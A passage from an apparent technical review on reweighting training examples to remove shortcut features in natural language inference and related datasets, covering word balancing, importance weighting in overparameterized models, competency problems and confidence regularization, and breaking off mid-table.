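Even when no one names the shortcut, someone has to decide how weak the weak model should be. Utama and colleagues' target of 60% to 70% accuracy has the advantage of using only training data. However, they derived it from the planted digit in MNLI and used it for tasks with two labels as well as three. An accuracy of 60% is close to chance with two equally common labels but nearly twice chance with three. The sample also matters, since one of their ten models learned nothing and stayed at 33%. Such a failure is easy to notice, and the run is easy to repeat.

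There is no comparable rule for choosing model size or training time. If the main model's accuracy on MNLI falls to 28%, the weak learner is clearly far too strong, but a smaller drop could mean either that the main model has stopped using a shortcut or that it has lost useful information. Jeon and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied how long the bias experts trained. After 2,000 steps of expert training, the main model scored 83.8% on MNLI and 68.0% on HANS. After 10,000 steps the figures were 83.3% and 71.0%, and after three full passes they were 82.7% and 72.6%. Someone choosing by MNLI accuracy alone would pick the shortest training, which helped least on HANS.

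The main model's training time can matter more than the example weights. When Rajič and colleagues stopped training at the lowest validation loss, BERT scored 52.2% on HANS with ordinary cross-entropy. Without early stopping it scored 64.8%, a larger gain than that of any method in the HANS table. Their validation data came from MNLI and contained the same shortcuts, so it gave no indication that longer training would improve the HANS score.

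Validation data without the shortcut would solve this, but building them usually requires knowing what the shortcut is. Rajič and colleagues chose $\gamma$ on HANS itself. Orgad and Belinkov point out that Just Train Twice needs labels for the affected groups to select a model. ShortcutScore needs its 500 clean examples. Jeon and colleagues leave open how to tune their settings without leaking information about the shortcut.

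Orgad and Belinkov avoid using such data by choosing the strongest weighting that keeps at least 95% of the best accuracy on the task. This criterion assumes that stronger weights always remove more of the shortcut. It would have selected $\gamma=10$ for BERT in Rajič and colleagues' experiments, where that setting kept 98% of the best MNLI accuracy but reversed the overlap rule.

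## The case that weights cannot remove a shortcut

All of these methods assume that a model trained on balanced data will not learn the shortcut. Serrano and colleagues tested this by balancing thousands of words at once and found strong signs of the shortcuts in nearly all the models they trained. Separate theoretical work shows that a large network trained for long enough can reach the same solution regardless of how the training examples are weighted.

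### Balancing thousands of words

In natural language inference, the presence of a single word somewhere in the two sentences should reveal nothing about the label. Serrano and colleagues therefore aimed for equal label shares for every word, as Schuster and colleagues had for phrases in FEVER. With $K$ labels and example weights $q_i$, the constraint for word $j$ and label $y$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,j\text{ in }i,\;y_i=y} q_i}{\sum_{i:\,j\text{ in }i} q_i}=\frac{1}{K}.$$

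They applied it to every word that occurs at least 100 times in the training data, which gave 3,866 words for SNLI. An optimizer then minimized the sum of the squared differences between the two sides. To keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1, they wrote each one as $q_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$ and let the optimizer choose the $z_i$ freely. In training they multiplied each example's loss by $q_i$ times the number of examples, so the average weight is 1. These weights can fall below 1, unlike Schuster and colleagues' weights for FEVER.

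The table shows the remaining imbalance, which is the average difference between a label's weighted share and $1/K$ over all words and labels. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and QQP is the set of Quora question pairs.

| Dataset | Words | Imbalance, equal weights | Imbalance, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
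| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 |

The weights removed about 70% of the imbalance on QNLI and QQP but only 30% on SNLI. The SNLI average is somewhat misleading, because nearly all the words most closely tied to a label became better balanced or stayed about the same. On MNLI the imbalance almost quadrupled, though Serrano and colleagues point out that it was small to begin with. Equal weights would have scored better, so the MNLI result comes from a weakness in the optimization, not a limit on what weights can achieve. The researchers left MNLI out of their remaining experiments.

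### Testing the trained models

To find out whether a model uses these words, Serrano and colleagues compared its accuracy on two groups of test examples. For each label, they chose the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the training data, leaving out very common words such as "the". The usual group contains examples that have one of the chosen words and the label associated with it, and the unusual group contains those that have a chosen word and a different label. An example with several chosen words can be in both groups.

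If the model ignores the words, it should be about as accurate on one group as on the other. A permutation test calculates the probability that the usual group would have at least its observed number of correct answers if correct answers were distributed at random. Suppose a word occurs in ten usual and five unusual examples, and a model gets all ten usual examples and two of the unusual ones right. There are 455 ways to distribute 12 correct answers over 15 examples, and in 10 of them every usual example is correct, so the probability is 10/455, or 0.022.

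They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a larger successor to BERT, three times on each version of each dataset. Because a pretrained model could have learned the associations before fine-tuning, they also trained recurrent networks from scratch, once per version. The table gives the p-values, with the range over three runs for RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Model | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
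| SNLI | RoBERTa-large | $1.9\times10^{-35}$ to $2.2\times10^{-23}$ | $1.2\times10^{-14}$ to $3.2\times10^{-14}$ |
| QNLI | RoBERTa-large | 0.0057 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| QQP | RoBERTa-large | $2.4\times10^{-26}$ to $2.3\times10^{-17}$ | $7.6\times10^{-20}$ to $1.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| SNLI | Recurrent network | $5.9\times10^{-83}$ | $2.0\times10^{-75}$ |
| QNLI | Recurrent network | $3.1\times10^{-61}$ | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ |
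| QQP | Recurrent network | about $10^{-638}$ | about $10^{-762}$ |

On SNLI and QQP, the weights weakened the evidence of a shortcut in RoBERTa, but it remained very strong. The recurrent networks had seen no other data, so pretraining can't explain the evidence that remained in them. The paper says their p-values continued to rise with the weights, but on QQP the p-value fell.

QNLI is a partial exception. None of the three RoBERTa models trained with the weights showed significant evidence of the shortcut. But the evidence was already weak without the weights, with one of the three p-values above the usual threshold of 0.05. The recurrent network trained on the weighted data also still showed a clear difference.

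A p-value depends on the number of test examples as well as on how much the model relies on a shortcut, so it can't measure that reliance by itself. If the usual group had 5,000 examples and the unusual group 3,000, and the model got 90% of them right overall, a p-value of $10^{-23}$ would correspond to an accuracy gap of about 7 points between the groups, and one of $10^{-14}$ to a gap of about 5. With groups a quarter of that size, the same p-values would require gaps about twice as large. The very small p-values in the table are therefore compatible with either a modest or a serious shortcut, and the change from one column to the next doesn't show what share of the shortcut the weights removed.

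The test also assumes that both groups are equally difficult apart from the shortcut, which may not be true. Serrano and colleagues give the example of "favorite", one of the words most typical of neutral pairs in SNLI. Photo captions don't reveal what anyone's favorite thing is, so a hypothesis containing the word is nearly always neutral, and the few with other labels may be of lower quality. A model that ignored the word could still do worse on those few examples.

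They suggest that the weights did so little for a similar reason. Even with larger weights, the model trains on a smaller variety of unusual examples, which is the problem effective sample size tries to measure.

### Word pairs become less balanced

Serrano and colleagues' other explanation is that balancing single words can unbalance combinations of words. From each dataset, they drew 200 random bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, that occur at least once with every label. They measured how far the labels of examples containing each bigram differ from the overall label distribution. Weighting increased the average difference from 0.059 to 0.122 on SNLI, from 0.134 to 0.173 on QNLI, and from 0.215 to 0.224 on QQP.

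If bigrams predict labels, a model can learn the bigrams and also pick up the single words in them. Serrano and colleagues conclude that balancing words and longer phrases at the same time is probably not feasible, and that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove the shortcuts from models.

Some of the increase may come from uneven weights rather than a new pattern in the language. For example, a bigram might occur in ten examples of each of three labels. If one of those 30 examples has a weight of 30 and the rest have a weight of 1, that example's label rises from 33% to 66% of the total weight. Most bigrams are rare, so a few large weights could have this effect on many of them. A model could still learn such an accidental association from the weighted data, but the experiment doesn't show that the models relied on these bigrams.

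### Weights on a model that fits every example

The theoretical argument applies to any kind of data. A model is overparameterized if it has enough parameters to label every training example correctly. A smaller model has to get some examples wrong, and the example weights influence which ones, but an overparameterized model doesn't have to get any wrong.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish photos of cats and dogs over 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, a larger weight on dogs led it to label more test images as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to its predictions. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted networks agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of networks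 that differed only in their random starting points. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which remove some random variation, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, but the effect of the weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes.

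The shape of cross-entropy loss explains why the effect fades. With two labels, write $m$ for the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the other's. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ once the margin is large. An example with weight $w$ then contributes

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

Weighting an example by $w$ has the same effect as subtracting $\log w$ from its margin. For a weight of 256, that is about 5.5, which matters a great deal when the margin is 5 but very little when it is 500. Because the loss never reaches zero, training keeps increasing the margins even after the model gets every example right. For a linear model, the boundary between the classes approaches the one that leaves the largest possible distance to the nearest training examples. That boundary depends on the positions of the examples, not their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan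 (2021) later formalized this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

The same approximation applies to a product of experts. With two labels, if the bias model assigns probability $b$ to the correct label, the loss is close to $\frac{1-b}{b}e^{-m}$ when the main model's margin $m$ is large. A confident main model therefore trains as if each example had the fixed weight $(1-b)/b$, so combining predictions does not avoid the problem if training continues for long enough.

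### Memorizing the counterexamples

Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, so their experiments don't show whether a model will use a shortcut. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies that question with images. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, hair color is associated with gender, and blond men are the rarest group. Sagawa and colleagues gave each combination of label and shortcut the same total weight, varied the model's size, and measured its error on the group where it did worst.

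| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error, training | Worst-group error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit all training data | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | Small model (90 features) | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models were better on average but worse on the rare groups, even though they had labeled every training example from those groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that these models use the shortcut for most examples and memorize the exceptions.

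One explanation for why weights cannot remove a shortcut uses a linear model whose inputs include a real feature, a shortcut and many random numbers that let the model memorize individual examples. Long training leads to the solution that fits the training data with the smallest parameters, and memorizing an example makes the parameters larger. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorize only the counterexamples, so the sum of its squared parameters is at most a constant plus an amount proportional to the number of counterexamples. If the real feature is noisier than the shortcut, a model that uses it must memorize some fraction of all the examples, so this sum grows with the whole dataset. When counterexamples are rare, the shortcut therefore requires smaller parameters, and weights don't change the number of examples to memorize. By this reasoning, a model that relies on "nobody" in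 SNLI has only 13 exceptions to memorize, whether their weight is 1 or 122.

The formal proof covers an extreme case, with at least 2,000 examples that follow the shortcut for every counterexample. In simulations, a ratio of nine to one was enough for larger models to do worse than smaller ones on the worst group. When both groups were the same size, larger models did better, so the harm depends on the data as well as on model size. The experiments used only images and artificial data, and the real feature in language may be more or less noisy than the shortcut.

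### Weights that change during training

Some methods, such as focal loss, update the example weights as the model learns. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to many such methods in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training.

The simplest case is a linear model that predicts a number. With squared loss, each training step changes its parameters $\theta$ by

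$$\theta^{(t+1)}-\theta^{(t)}=-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\bigl(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\bigr)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $q_i^{(t)}$ the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Every step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only how much of each. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one total change of this kind makes the model fit all the examples. Any weights that bring the training error to zero must therefore lead to the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and a method that keeps increasing the weight of the worse-predicted group all ended at the same solution.

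They proved a similar result for very wide neural networks with squared loss. For classification without regularization, the proof covers only linear models. It also requires every weight to settle at a value above zero, so it doesn't apply to deleting examples. Focal loss, whose weights can shrink toward zero, may not meet this condition.

These proofs cover wide, fully connected networks trained for an unlimited time. The NLI experiments in the preceding sections mostly used BERT, which has a different design, and trained it for only a few passes. The proofs therefore don't contradict the gains that weights produced on HANS and FEVER Symmetric, but they suggest those gains could shrink with longer training. Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned for 15 passes, more than usual for BERT but far fewer than the 100 after which Byrd and Lipton saw the effect settle. The weights' fading effect may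 have contributed to the results of Serrano and colleagues, who did not test this by varying the length of training.

### Ways to preserve the effect

The most direct remedy is to stop training before the effect of the weights fades. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models this early phase theoretically, but only for squared loss and for behavior on the training data. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite large comparisons in which weighting methods still did not clearly beat ordinary training on real applications.

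Stopping early can also leave the model dependent on the shortcut, because networks often learn shortcuts first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. The network learns the shortcut exponentially fast and then predicts most examples correctly, so little error remains for learning the real rule. If counterexamples are rare enough, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the others. The same amount of training would have taught it the rule if there had been no shortcut.

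When LaBonte and Muthukumar made counterexamples more common in simulations, the network eventually learned the real rule, although some of its neurons still represented the shortcut. They did not study example weights, but their network receives new examples at every step and so has nothing to memorize. In that setting, a larger weight on counterexamples should have much the same effect as making them more common. This suggests that weights are more useful when a model sees each example only once or a few times. The simulations also fit Rajič and colleagues' HANS result, which was better without early stopping. A project that stops early to preserve the effect of its weights may stop before the model has learned the harder rule.

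Regularization can preserve the effect of the weights for longer. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, which limits how far the margins can grow. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored part of the weights' effect, whereas dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty, which nobody has a principled way to choose. Zhai and colleagues show that, for a wide network, the penalty has to be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. If the network's squared loss on the training data falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

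Unlike weighting, deleting examples reduces the number that a model would have to memorize if it ignored the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed examples until every group was the same size as the smallest. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the data, and a large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained with weights on all the data had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

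Balancing by deletion would leave few examples of some language shortcuts. SNLI has 2,381 examples with "nobody", nearly all of them contradictions, and deleting enough contradictions to balance the labels would leave about 20 examples in total. *When More is Less* (2023) tested deletion on medical data combined from two hospitals, where a model can use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Balancing the data often improved results for the worst-performing group but sometimes failed, partly because it left less data.

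Another option is to change the loss function. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the problem to the exponential shape of cross-entropy and not to the size of the model. The proposed loss falls more slowly, roughly as $m^{-\alpha}$ for large margins. A weighted example then contributes

$$w\,m^{-\alpha}=\left(\frac{m}{w^{1/\alpha}}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

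The weight now divides the margin instead of subtracting from it. With $\alpha=2$, an example with a weight of 4 needs twice the margin of an example with a weight of 1 to reach the same loss, however large the margins become. In Wang's experiments, neural networks trained with the weighted version of this loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy. The theory covers only linear models.

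*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives weights that account for overparameterization when only the last layer of a network is retrained. On image tasks, these weights did better than the standard ratio of class frequencies. This is evidence against the claim that weights never matter in overparameterized models, although the correct weight differs from the one that importance weighting gives.

Recent results for language models are mixed. According to *DataFlex* (2026), Sow and colleagues improved the training of large language models by giving more weight to examples with higher loss, but they aimed to improve overall performance, not to remove a shortcut. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tried to change how often four language models decline to answer, by reweighting the fine-tuning examples that seemed to influence this most. Increasing the weights and deleting the examples both had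 unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted, and the effects did not vary consistently with the strength of the weights. Rewriting the same examples had clearer effects. This agrees with He and colleagues' conclusion that a dataset in which every label leaks needs new or altered examples, but declining to answer is a different behavior from using a shortcut.

### What complete balance would remove

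Even with a perfect weighting method, practitioners would have to choose which features to balance. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing too few features leaves shortcuts in the data, while balancing too many removes what the model is supposed to learn. They discuss adding and removing examples, but their argument applies equally to weighting because it concerns the resulting data distribution.

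Their first example is a training set for judging whether a phrase is positive or negative.

| Training phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get every phrase right by memorizing the pairs. It would then label "not very good" as positive, because it contains "very good", and would have to guess the label of "good" alone. Shortcuts of this kind could explain Serrano and colleagues' results.

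Balancing pairs of words as well would remove this shortcut, but it can also remove the real rule. In the exclusive-or function, the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Adding examples until every pair of input values occurs equally often with both labels leaves nothing to learn. Likewise, if the longest document in a text dataset has $n$ features, balancing every combination of up to $n$ features makes the labels independent of the documents. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough of the real signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

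They also doubt that such a balance would be desirable. Much of what people know about the world consists of associations that usually hold, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. A model without such expectations would have nothing to fall back on when a sentence leaves out the context, as most sentences do. For regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that using a spurious feature can improve in-distribution performance.

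Schwartz and Stanovsky prefer to train models on a wider range of contexts, including negation and sarcasm, and to let them decline to answer or ask for more information. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, although nothing in the sentence shows whether the surprise was pleasant. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not fall back on even where the data support them.

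Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is weaker against correcting only one or two known shortcuts. After "nobody" is balanced across three labels, nearly all combinations of words can still predict the label, including those that express the meaning of the sentences. They accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and help models generalize, but reject the idea that a dataset can be free of every shortcut and still teach the task.

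## Whether an easily guessed label marks a bad example

A label can be easy to guess because one word decides much of the meaning, but all of these weights treat a high bias probability $b$ as a sign that an example teaches a shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, pair the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts it. A hypothesis-only model would probably guess the label from "not". If it gave contradiction a probability of 0.90, the weight $1-b$ would cut the example's influence to a tenth. But a human reader needs "not" too, because without it the hypothesis no longer contradicts the premise.

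The value of $b$ therefore reflects both the meaning of negation and the annotators' habit of negating a premise to contradict it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) attributes the correlation to the habit, because negation words are correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text written under more natural conditions. This may be slightly overstated, since Zhang and colleagues found that clues learned from SNLI hypotheses also had some predictive value on SICK. Even in a dataset where "not" is equally common with every label, it still determines the label of many individual pairs.

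### No word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label, so that with $K$ labels

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{K}$$

for every feature $x_i$. They count language understanding tasks among these problems, which makes every correlation between one word and a label spurious. This includes "amazing" in film reviews. A system built only to sort reviews should use the word, because reviews that contain it are usually positive. But a competent reader also checks for negation, metaphor and sarcasm, and a test of language understanding should require the same.

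They model an annotator as thinking of examples from an unbiased distribution with two labels and rejecting some of them. If an example combines the feature with the less favored label, the annotator rejects it with probability $r$ and thinks of another. The favored label's share among examples with the feature is then $1/(2-r)$, which is 67% for $r=0.5$ and 91% for $r=0.9$. Collecting more data from the same annotators doesn't change this share and only makes the bias easier to detect.

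To find the affected words, they compare a label's share $\hat p$ among a word's $n$ occurrences with the share $p_0$ expected without a shortcut:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

For SNLI, $p_0$ is one third. Testing 28,000 words at the usual threshold would produce many false alarms, so they apply a Bonferroni correction, dividing a significance level of 0.01 by the number of words. This gives a $z$ threshold of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times exceeds it if one label's share is above 57%, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. With the counts that Serrano and colleagues give for "nobody", $z$ is about 68.

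The test also picks out common words that a ranking by strength of association would miss, such as "for" and "to", which have the two highest $z$ values for neutral. A high $z$ means that a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the correlation may still be small or harmless, so Gardner and colleagues checked whether models use such words. They trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words without context. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The label's predicted probability was higher for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They acknowledge that a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

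Under this definition, reweighting should aim for equal label shares for every word, as Serrano and colleagues tried to do. Gardner and colleagues are less comfortable with filtering, because it discards a whole example over one of its words and could remove "nobody" from SNLI altogether. Filtering does reduce the correlations, however. They found that far fewer words exceeded the threshold in a filtered subset of SNLI than in a random sample of the same size. An earlier method had selected the examples in that subset because models' confidence in the correct labels fluctuated during training.

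### Words that predict the label and words that change it

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two properties that this definition conflates. A feature is uninformative if the label's distribution is the same whatever the feature's value. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing that feature would never change the label. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged, so the word is informative even though the label is invariant to it. Eisenstein thinks efforts to remove shortcuts should focus on correlations like this, because they can easily reverse among other reviewers.

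Negation can affect the label even when its presence alone doesn't help predict it. Eisenstein's toy grammar produces positive sentences such as "The pizza was great" and "The pizza wasn't disappointing", and negative ones such as "The pizza was disappointing" and "The pizza wasn't great". If $\beta_+$ is the share of positive sentences without negation and $\beta_-$ is the share of negative sentences without it, then negation is uninformative when $\beta_+=\beta_-$, and the adjective is uninformative when $\beta_+=1-\beta_-$. Both conditions hold only when half of the sentences with each label are negated. Even then, adding or removing "n't" reverses the sentiment.

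For example, suppose that $\beta_+=0.95$ and $\beta_-=0.80$, with equal numbers of both labels. A negated verb then predicts a negative review 80% of the time, and a positive adjective predicts a positive one 83% of the time. Importance weights that make negation uninformative also make the adjective more predictive, raising its figure to 87.5%.

"Wasn't" and "great" are both informative and both affect the label, so neither property is a reason to balance only "wasn't". Researchers who single out negation rely on something else, such as knowledge of how annotators wrote the hypotheses. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define a spurious feature usefully without such knowledge of the task.

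### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues describe the role of "not" with two probabilities. Write $x_i$ for a word, $x_{-i}$ for the rest of the input, and $Y(\cdot)$ for the label the example would have after a change to the word. The probability of necessity is

$$\text{PN}=P\bigl(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y \;\big|\; X_i=x_i,\;x_{-i},\;Y=y\bigr),$$

the probability that an example with the word would lose its label $y$ if another suitable word replaced it. The probability of sufficiency is

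$$\text{PS}=P\bigl(Y(X_i=x_i)=y \;\big|\; X_i\neq x_i,\;x_{-i},\;Y\neq y\bigr),$$

the probability that inserting the word into an example with a different label would produce $y$. Both are then averaged over contexts. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction and a low probability of sufficiency, because many negated hypotheses do not contradict their premises.

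Word overlap is the same kind of feature as the word "not". The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and makes the pair neutral. A perfect model would therefore use both features, which are the two standard shortcuts in NLI. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1-\text{PS}$, and they admit that by this measure almost every feature in language is spurious to some degree, since context can change the effect of any word.

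Joshi and colleagues object to Gardner and colleagues' position because a model's answer should depend on a necessary feature. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model can use "not" in every sentence that contains it and still predict each label equally often across those sentences, as Eisenstein's balanced grammar shows. The two groups disagree mainly about the target distribution $Q$. Gardner and colleagues want equal label shares for every word, whereas Joshi and colleagues expect a necessary word to remain correlated with the label even in data free of annotators' habits. If Joshi and colleagues are right, a uniform target removes some real signal, and the correct target would be the word's label shares in natural text, which someone would have to measure.

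Joshi and colleagues also tested the effect of balancing labels. They divided MNLI into pairs with high and low word overlap, gave each group equal numbers of every label, and trained RoBERTa-large on one group at a time. The model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap did not predict the label in its training data. When they repeated the test with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks added to some hypotheses, accuracy was similar with and without the marks.

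The likely reason is that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. Entailed pairs with high overlap often depend on synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week". Low-overlap ones may require facts about the world, such as that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Training on only one group is a harsher test than reweighting a full dataset, but it shows that balanced labels can't replace missing kinds of examples. In another experiment, removing overlap from the model's internal representation sharply reduced accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, while removing the exclamation marks made little difference.

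### The accuracy that corrections cost

If $b$ contains real signal, correcting for it should make the main model worse on ordinary test data, and it usually does. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found in *Mind the Trade-off* that a product of experts with overlap features lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI's test set by 1.6 points. Most of the loss was on examples that the bias-only model could solve, from which the main model had learned little. Adding the bias-only model's predictions back at test time restored the lost accuracy, but also the poor results on HANS.

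Some of the lost in-distribution accuracy is intended. Xiong and colleagues proved that, with two labels, an ideal corrected model's answer differs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives the latter a higher probability than the whole input justifies. Suppose the probability of contradiction is 0.85 given the whole sentence pair, but the bias-only model gives it 0.90. The corrected model divides each label's probability given the whole pair by its bias-only probability. Contradiction scores 0.85/0.90, or 0.94, and the other label scores 0.15/0.10, or 1.50, so the model chooses the other label. The rest of the pair is evidence against contradiction here, and a correction is supposed to follow that evidence. If the bias-only model had given contradiction 0.80, the scores would be 1.06 and 0.75, and the answer would stay the same.

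An overconfident bias-only model therefore changes answers that should have stayed the same. The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. With $T=1.5$, a prediction of 0.97, with the rest split evenly between two other labels, becomes 0.89. The order of the labels does not change. Dirichlet calibration, the correction behind most of the gains already described, is more flexible. It applies a linear transformation to the logarithms of all the probabilities, so it can correct different labels by different amounts:

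$$\tilde b=\text{softmax}(W\log b+c)$$

Xiong and colleagues fitted $W$ and $c$ by minimizing cross-entropy. The table shows how the correction affected BERT's accuracy on MNLI's ordinary development set, where standard training reached 84.2%.

| Training | Overlap features | Small-sample model | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 82.8% → 84.1% | 80.7% → 82.3% | 83.2% → 82.7% |
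| Residual fitting | 81.8% → 83.6% | 80.2% → 81.9% | 83.5% → 82.8% |
| Weight $1/b$ | 82.5% → 83.7% | 78.7% → 81.5% | 83.1% → 82.5% |

The first two bias-only models were overconfident, and calibrating them recovered between about 40% and 90% of the lost accuracy. With the small-sample model, accuracy on HANS also rose, from 69.0% to 70.7% for the product and from 64.7% to 68.2% for the weights. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, so calibration strengthened the correction and slightly increased the loss of accuracy. Much of the accuracy that seemed to be lost by removing an overlap shortcut was therefore lost because the shortcut was measured badly. However, calibration can't separate habit from meaning, because a perfectly calibrated $b$ for "not" accurately estimates how well the word predicts the label, whatever the reason.

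### Easy examples that BERT solves differently

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, examined whether ordinary BERT relies on the same words as a biased model when both get an example right. They removed each word in turn, recorded how much the correct label's score changed in each model, and compared the two patterns of change. To set the threshold for calling two patterns different, they used the judgments of two annotators on whether the models had used similar evidence in 1,000 examples.

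On MNLI, the biased model and BERT relied on different patterns for 32.0% of the easy examples when the biased model saw only the hypothesis, and for 32.4% when it was TinyBERT. On FEVER, they differed for about a third of the easy examples with a claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. In one MNLI pair, the biased model predicted contradiction mainly from "never", while BERT used the phrase "never worked" together with "worked" in the premise. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving such examples less weight wastes training data.

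The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because Amirkhani and Pilehvar did not train a new model that keeps these examples. They also point out that BERT may have used a different shortcut. The derivation of importance weights depends only on how well the shortcut predicts the label, not on which words a model uses. Their results by label are more useful in practice. BERT and the biased model differed most often on supported claims in FEVER and least often on refuted ones, where they mostly used the same cues. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest reducing the weights of supported claims less. By the same measure, the assumption behind the weights holds best for contradictions, the label that negation predicts.

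### Softer labels instead of smaller weights

Confidence regularization, which Utama and colleagues proposed to avoid the loss of accuracy, keeps every example at full weight and makes its label less certain. They first train an ordinary BERT model, the teacher, on the original labels. If the teacher gives label $k$ a probability of $\hat p_k$, the new target for that label is

$$S_k=\frac{\hat p_k^{\,1-b}}{\sum_j \hat p_j^{\,1-b}}.$$

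A second BERT model then trains on these targets with the loss $-\sum_k S_k\log p_k$. Suppose the teacher gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. With $b=0.1$ the targets are 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04, so little changes. With $b=0.8$ they are 0.47, 0.28 and 0.24. As $b$ approaches 1, all three approach one third. The method has no setting to tune, which is an advantage when the only data without the shortcut is the test set.

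The earlier example of 100 sentences, in which 90 are contradictions with $b=0.90$ and ten have other labels with $b=0.05$, shows how much of the shortcut remains. If the teacher gives every correct label a probability of 0.98, the average target for contradiction falls from 90% to about 40%, compared with 33% under importance weights and 49% under $1-b$. All 100 examples still count equally. The method's weakness is that its targets come from the teacher, not the annotators. If the teacher mislabels a counterexample by applying the shortcut, $b$ is low and the main model learns to copy the mistake.

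Confidence regularization raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, averaged over five runs, almost the same as the product's 69.2%. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. Confidence regularization helped less with a hypothesis-only model, raising accuracy on MNLI's hard examples from 76.8% to 78.3%, compared with 79.8% for the product. Ordinary MNLI accuracy was 84.6% with confidence regularization and 83.5% with the product.

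On FEVER, Utama and colleagues also tested Schuster and colleagues' phrase-based weights.

| Training | FEVER development set | Symmetric, first edition | Symmetric, second edition |
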